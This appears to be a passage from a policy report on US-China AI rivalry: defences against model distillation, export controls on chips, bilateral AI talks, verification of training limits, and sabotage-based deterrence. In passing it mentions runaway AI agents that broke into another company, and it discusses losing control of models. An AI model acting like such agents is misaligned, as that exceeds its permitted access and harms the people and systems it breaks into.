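Providers can also make each answer less useful for training. The most common method is to show only a summary of the model's reasoning. In the trace-rewriting experiments, training on full solutions improved small student models far more than training on bare answers. But hiding o1's reasoning did not stop DeepSeek from catching up within months, and copiers can ask for explanations instead. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for honest users to check the model's work.

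A newer idea is to leave the reasoning visible but write it so that a student learns badly from it. *Antidistillation Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Yash Savani and colleagues, does this by changing how the teacher chooses each token *w*:

q(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(λ · Δ(w))

Here *p* is the teacher's normal probability of choosing a token, and Δ estimates how much training on that token would damage a student. The provider does not know the copier's model, so it calculates Δ on a stand-in model. The number λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher would choose one wording 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and that λΔ is 0.5 higher for the second. The probability of the second then rises from 40 to 52 per cent. Over thousands of tokens, these small changes made students noticeably worse at mathematics than students trained on ordinary answers from an equally accurate teacher.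 If λ is too high, the teacher's answers get worse for paying customers as well.

The trace-rewriting study tested a simpler defence, in which a language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it. Student models learned much less from the rewritten text, while the teacher's accuracy held steady or improved. The same technique could plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that later appears in the student's answers and helps to prove where its training data came from.

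Just Security reports that Anthropic is developing defences of this general kind. They have had little testing against a well-funded copier, who could rewrite the text again with another model or keep only the examples that help. They also don't stop a copier from using Claude to grade answers. When Claude only picks the better of two answers, there is no reasoning to alter, and a deliberately wrong choice would also mislead honest customers. Gavin Leech roughly estimates that grading and selection by frontier models accounted for four fifths of Kimi K3's gains from distillation.

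### Refusing to sell

Anthropic has long refused to sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from countries it does not serve. Before then, a Chinese company could have bought access through a subsidiary in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

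The ban did not stop the copying. The largest campaigns Anthropic has described took place between April and July 2026, more than half a year later. But the ban forced the copiers to use resellers, which makes their access less reliable and gives lawyers clearer evidence of evasion. It also shut out Chinese-owned businesses that only wanted help with their work, and some of them probably turned to the same resellers.

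Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share warnings about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. When one company catches a reseller, the others can then spot it more easily. But if one company flags a customer by mistake, that customer could lose access to all of them. Competitors also have to be careful about antitrust law when they discuss whom to serve.

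The strictest commercial measure is to keep the strongest models off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This prevents distillation, which requires querying the model. But a Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on one set of hacking tests within six months, and most security researchers had to work without Mythos 5 in the meantime. Withholding a model also costs its developer sales.

### Contracts, copyright and secrets

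A provider whose terms forbid distillation can sue a customer who breaks them. But that customer is usually a reseller using a false name, and a developer that buys transcripts from the reseller has no contract with the provider.

Copyright is even less suited to preventing the copying of models. American law protects only works with a human author, so a model's answers generally have no copyright. A provider that claimed otherwise would also have trouble explaining why its own training on other people's writing was fair use. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

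It is unclear whether trade-secret law can protect answers sold to the public. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) notes that a company would also have to prove a link between its model's outputs and a competitor's abilities. Watermarks might eventually help with that. According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may apply more directly because the copiers used false credentials. But American prosecutors can rarely bring people in China to trial.

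### The White House memorandum and Congress

In its April 2026 memorandum, known as NSTM-4, the White House classed foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security. It also judged the computer-fraud and trade-secret laws inadequate, according to SUN MEDIA's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The White House promised to share intelligence with American developers, but a memorandum cannot create new offences. That is up to Congress, which by early December had these bills before it:

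| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that distil; a public list of offenders | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it |
| Bill on distillation guidance | NIST would advise companies on defences | Sponsors announced it in October |
| Remote-access bill | Extend export controls to rented chips | House passed it |
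| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the House defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | In the House defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including Dutch and Japanese ones | In the House defence bill |

Reports differ on the first bill's progress. Huxiu reported in early July that the whole House had passed it, but almost three weeks later SUN MEDIA mentioned only the committee's unopposed vote. It was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that Congress should pass it to buy time to develop American models safely. The NIST bill, which Johnson (2026) describes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, is milder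 and has sponsors from both parties.

The chip bills have come further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the House version included all three by 8 December.

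Critics of the Model Theft Act object that it relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. They want the act to cover only systematic extraction combined with deliberate account fraud, and to explicitly protect open models and safety research. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, so that the government does not simply repeat what AI companies tell it.

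Distillation is an ordinary research method. *s1* trained an open model on a Google model's answers and published the results for anyone to use. The Act targets foreign companies, but a definition based on terms of service would treat a foreign university that trained a model this way much like a company running thousands of false accounts. Because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict competing models, government sanctions for breaking those terms would protect both companies from competition as well as fraud.

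### Sanctions

The government could add companies that copy American models to the Commerce Department's Entity List without a new law. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. To add a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy.

Just Security proposes starting with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If they kept copying models, the government would stop American cloud companies from renting them chips for training, and impose sanctions on the resellers involved and on staff who ran the copying campaigns. As a last step, it would block the companies' assets and dealings under American jurisdiction. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it, since the aim is to change the companies' behaviour.

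The Entity List has a discouraging record. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks on software, and Anthropic accuses the company of distilling Claude. The listing did not cripple Z.ai, though the company might have done better without it.

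Companies can also get round a listing by renting chips or using new subsidiaries, which some listed Chinese companies have set up within weeks. A rule that extended restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies would have made this harder. The department suspended it until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Wildeford and Bearman favour using a law that punishes significant theft of trade secrets and covers anyone who gives the thieves substantial help, including resellers. The government first used it in February 2026. Sanctions would hurt Alibaba more than a small start-up because Alibaba does so much business abroad. Sanctions on Alibaba would also affect foreign companies that rely on its cloud, most of which have copied nothing.

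### Limits on chips

Export controls restrict what goes into training a model. The main American steps have been these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October–November 2023 | Tighter limits, which caught chips Nvidia had redesigned for China; licences for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced |
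| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, instead of presumed refusal |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still need licences |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

Not all of these steps tightened the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened them in January for chips one generation behind Blackwell. The May guidance clarified an existing license requirement and added no new restriction. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the requirement dated from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations, so it was unclear whether the requirement still applied after the government dropped that rule.

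### Rented and smuggled chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in Malaysian data centres, because export rules covered shipments but not remote use. Some companies physically carried their training data to Southeast Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), announced on 16 November, is meant to end remote use of advanced American chips by companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Anyone supplying these chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies. Officials decide each application individually. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

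The threshold for remote access to GPUs is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million assumed about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and that run would take about five months on 760 chips. A company could rent just under the limit in several places, but the rule counts the combined performance of data centres that are linked to work as one, and training across unlinked ones would be slow.

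The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers may therefore need a licence that Microsoft would not need for a data centre nearby. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or face future export restrictions. The rule's results will therefore not be clear until well into 2027.

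Smuggling is the other gap. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. He acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

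Nvidia now plans to require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips. Tracking would help most when chips disappear from a known data centre, but it would not reveal who was using a chip that had stayed in place.

### Whether controls help Huawei

Opponents of the controls, notably Huang, argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei's sales have grown at Nvidia's expense, which fits that argument. Supporters reply that a lack of advanced chips is holding China back. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that this lack was "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States".

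Both can be right, because controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's products while controls on equipment and memory limit how many it can make. Chinese factories already struggle to keep up with orders, so refusing China more Nvidia chips adds little to Huawei's output at first. Over several years, though, the extra revenue could pay for new factories and better designs. The MATCH Act would slow this by restricting the machines those factories need.

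Selling more American chips might not keep China dependent on them. Beijing also restricts purchases to support its own industry, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s it had licences for. Export controls probably hasten China's independence somewhat, but it still seems far off. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

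The companies have money at stake in this dispute too. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Anthropic favours tighter controls, which would weaken its Chinese competitors.

### How the two policies interact

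Distillation reduces the compute a developer needs, but training on Claude's answers still takes chips. A small fine-tuning run like the one in *s1* takes so few that no export rule can prevent it. Pre-training a strong base model, running reinforcement learning and serving millions of customers take thousands of chips, whatever data the developer has.

If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor *k*, and export controls divide the available compute by *m*, losing both the savings and the chips would delay a developer by

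t = 12 · (ln k + ln m) / ln g

months, where *g* is the yearly growth in its effective compute. The two delays simply add up. With *g* = 8, losing a twofold saving costs four months and losing a third of its chips costs 2.3, for a total of 6.3.

A lasting limit on chips sets China back more than a one-time cut, because it also lowers *g*. Suppose better methods cut costs fourfold a year in both countries, while the supply of chips doubles each year in America and stays level in China. Effective compute would then grow eightfold a year in America and fourfold in China. Each year China would make eight months' worth of American progress and fall another four months behind, whereas ending distillation would delay China only once. China's chip supply is actually growing, so the gap would widen more slowly than in this example.

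Each policy also makes it more tempting to evade the other. Nathan Lambert calls distillation a way of renting compute, and a developer with fewer chips has more reason to rent. Just Security describes distillation as the latest in a series of workarounds, after stockpiling, smuggling and offshore data centres. If American companies stopped distillation, a smuggled chip would be worth more to Moonshot.

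China can retaliate against either policy. The Chinese government has objected to the three chip bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and Martindale reports that it has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese AI models. American AI companies sell little in China, so Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals rather than target those companies. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which many advanced industries need.

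## Agreements between Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Three days later, President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year, and discussed AI safety. The two governments have agreed on several ways to discuss AI, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

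### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president.

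Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but they signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Officials next discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng (Zhang, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counts this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same officials therefore handle both AI safety and tariffs, which makes it easy to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

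Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the firmest results. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

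The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical to the Chinese list, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention such an agreement.

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Neither text would have required Washington to contact Beijing if OpenAI's runaway agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face.

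### Two accounts of the same meetings

The results of the Shenzhen meeting are harder to establish. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no terms. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

The next day Bessent described a further understanding, about military AI. He gave two versions of it, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for approval would violate the first version but probably not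 the second.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the meeting, mentions neither the guardrails nor a military rule. It quotes Xi's more general view that the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

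| Result | American side | Chinese side | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Next exchange "by November" | Next exchange "in November" | Leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen; unclear whether this was the exchange |
| Incident channel (September) | Confirmed | Confirmed | No sign yet that it is working |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Press report, no terms | Not in the state news agency's report | No published text |
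| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent announced it | Only a general call for human control | Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*: neither side has explained how it would work |

None of these agreements is a treaty, and the published texts contain no inspections or penalties. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) quotes a risk analyst who still saw "room for" an AI security hotline on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting. This suggests that the hotline agreed in September was not yet running. The two governments moved faster on trade. They created a Board of Trade in May, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

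Before the September talks, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposed five results. The governments delivered the hotline and part of a second proposal, a date for the next meeting. Their September lists omit the other three: a definition of a serious AI threat, a promise to publish alignment research, and a joint warning about losing control of AI. Still, analysts quoted in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

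### An accord that China has not signed

China is not a party to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six AI companies on 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are probably SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, because TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists their executives as being at the meeting.

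The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls the accord morally binding, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms that it creates no legal obligations. In a less favorable Axios article, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

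Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report that American officials had floated asking AI developers in both countries to police themselves and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump publicly rejected guardrails in the week of the state visit, even as his officials discussed them with China. Xi urged safeguards at the White House summit, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

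The accord may nevertheless help meet a Chinese condition. Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster said in a post that if Washington wanted to talk about rules, it should first show that they worked on its own companies, and suggested third-party audits. American companies have now promised such audits. The Center for American Progress adds that Illinois law will require them from January 2028, and that an unpublished federal framework already restricts American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones. Beijing has made no matching promise on behalf of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

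### How copying changes the bargain

On 8 September, Bessent gave the usual objection to a slowdown: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This assumes that Chinese developers can advance on their own. If they could only copy American models, a limit on American companies would limit them too, without any need to inspect Chinese data centres.

The less China depends on copying American models, the sooner inspectors would have to detect a violation of an agreement to slow down. If both countries promised to halve their pace and China secretly broke the promise, it could erase a six-month American lead in 12 months, provided it could match America's old pace without copying. An annual inspection could then come too late. If China could manage only 60 per cent of that pace, it would need five years to catch up, and an annual inspection would be enough. China's record so far is closer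 to the first case, though it could move towards the second if compute becomes more important to research.

China has the opposite worry, that American cheating would widen an existing lead from the first day. Copying gives China some protection, because its developers can learn from whatever American companies sell. But they cannot query a model that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps for its own researchers, so the most important thing for Beijing to verify is what American companies are doing with unreleased models.

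Copying also affects whether China would sign an agreement. If China expects to close the gap cheaply, it has little reason to accept an agreement that would keep it in second place. If it depends heavily on American models, it would give up less by signing, since an American slowdown would hold it back anyway, but Washington would also have less need for the agreement.

Apart from any wish to catch up, Beijing may want to sign an agreement because a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Center for American Progress argues that the party probably fears an uncontrollable model from an American company more than one from a Chinese company, because it thinks it can control its own developers. This is a guess about Beijing's thinking, but Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI are consistent with it.

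The measures against copying make negotiations harder. China's state broadcaster wanted the talks to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and the chip restrictions look like competition to Beijing. Brookings lists chip controls and Chinese access to American models among the issues the dialogue has to address. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the November restrictions could strain the truce. The leaders still met three days later, and Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Washington could offer to relax some restrictions in return for inspections, though Amodei wants to keep export controls during a slowdown.

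### What inspectors would have to check

A limit on training is mainly a limit on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, so inspectors would start by counting chips. This is fairly easy for chips made by TSMC and much harder for smuggled ones. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone means China's total at the end of 2025 could have been anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek's published training run in 28 hours.

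Hiding 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult. At full power, each H100 draws 700 watts, so that many would draw 70 megawatts before cooling. But finding a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. To check, an inspector could ask the developer to save copies of the weights at intervals during training, then rerun a short stretch from one copy and see whether the result matches the next. That would require access to the weights and data, which each side fears the other will steal. The two governments would need equipment that both trusted to do the check without revealing anything else.

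Better training methods would keep weakening any fixed limit. If they cut the computing power needed to train a given model by a factor of four each year, as Amodei guesses, a model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years. Distillation makes the problem worse, because no inspector will find a fine-tuning run as small as the one in *s1*.

Inspectors would also have to look inside the companies, because the riskiest models may never go on sale. Some of the parts already exist:

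| Task | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales and customs records; tracking software that Nvidia plans; a location-tracking bill in Congress | A shared register, and reliable figures for smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Power use and satellite images that reveal large sites | A right to enter, and a way to check training without exposing weights |
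| Watching developers | Outside evaluators at Anthropic; audits promised under the accord | Evaluators whom the other government trusts |
| Testing models | British and American tests of Chinese models; a Shanghai laboratory's tests of American ones | Shared tests and an agreed threshold for danger |

Chinese inspectors are unlikely to gain access to Anthropic soon, given that the US government barred even the company's own foreign staff from its best models in June. Shared testing is more realistic. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm. A Tsinghua University expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by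 another Tsinghua scholar, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

A promise not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of danger would be the easiest to check, because publication is visible to everyone. It would also suit Bessent, whose agenda before the September talks reportedly included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. But China would give up far more than the United States, because Chinese developers rely on open weights, while American companies seldom publish their best models. The understanding on military AI is the hardest to check, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person has to approve its strikes.

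### Deterrence as the alternative

If neither side will accept inspections, each could threaten to stop the other by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks on training, and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should make such a bid. They think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position.

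Deterrence doesn't require trust or a treaty, but it does require a clear threshold for action. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a bid for AI dominance might be a change in a training method inside one company. If the rival waited to learn how well the method worked, it might be too late to respond, but attacking on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary product.

Sabotage may also achieve too little to justify the risk. Developers keep copies of their weights and code and can resume training elsewhere. An attack that delayed American companies by three months would halve a six-month lead, but copying probably already saves Chinese developers two to six months without risking a war. As long as China can follow that closely, it has little reason to attack. That would change if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead became permanent.

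Deterrence also conflicts with other safety measures. It works only while data centres remain vulnerable to sabotage, but the security that keeps spies from stealing model weights also keeps saboteurs out. Deterrence does nothing about accidents either, because a company can lose control of a model without trying to dominate anyone. The Tsinghua expert warns that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A policy of mutual sabotage would make that mistake more likely and more dangerous, so the two governments would need a working incident channel even more than they do now.
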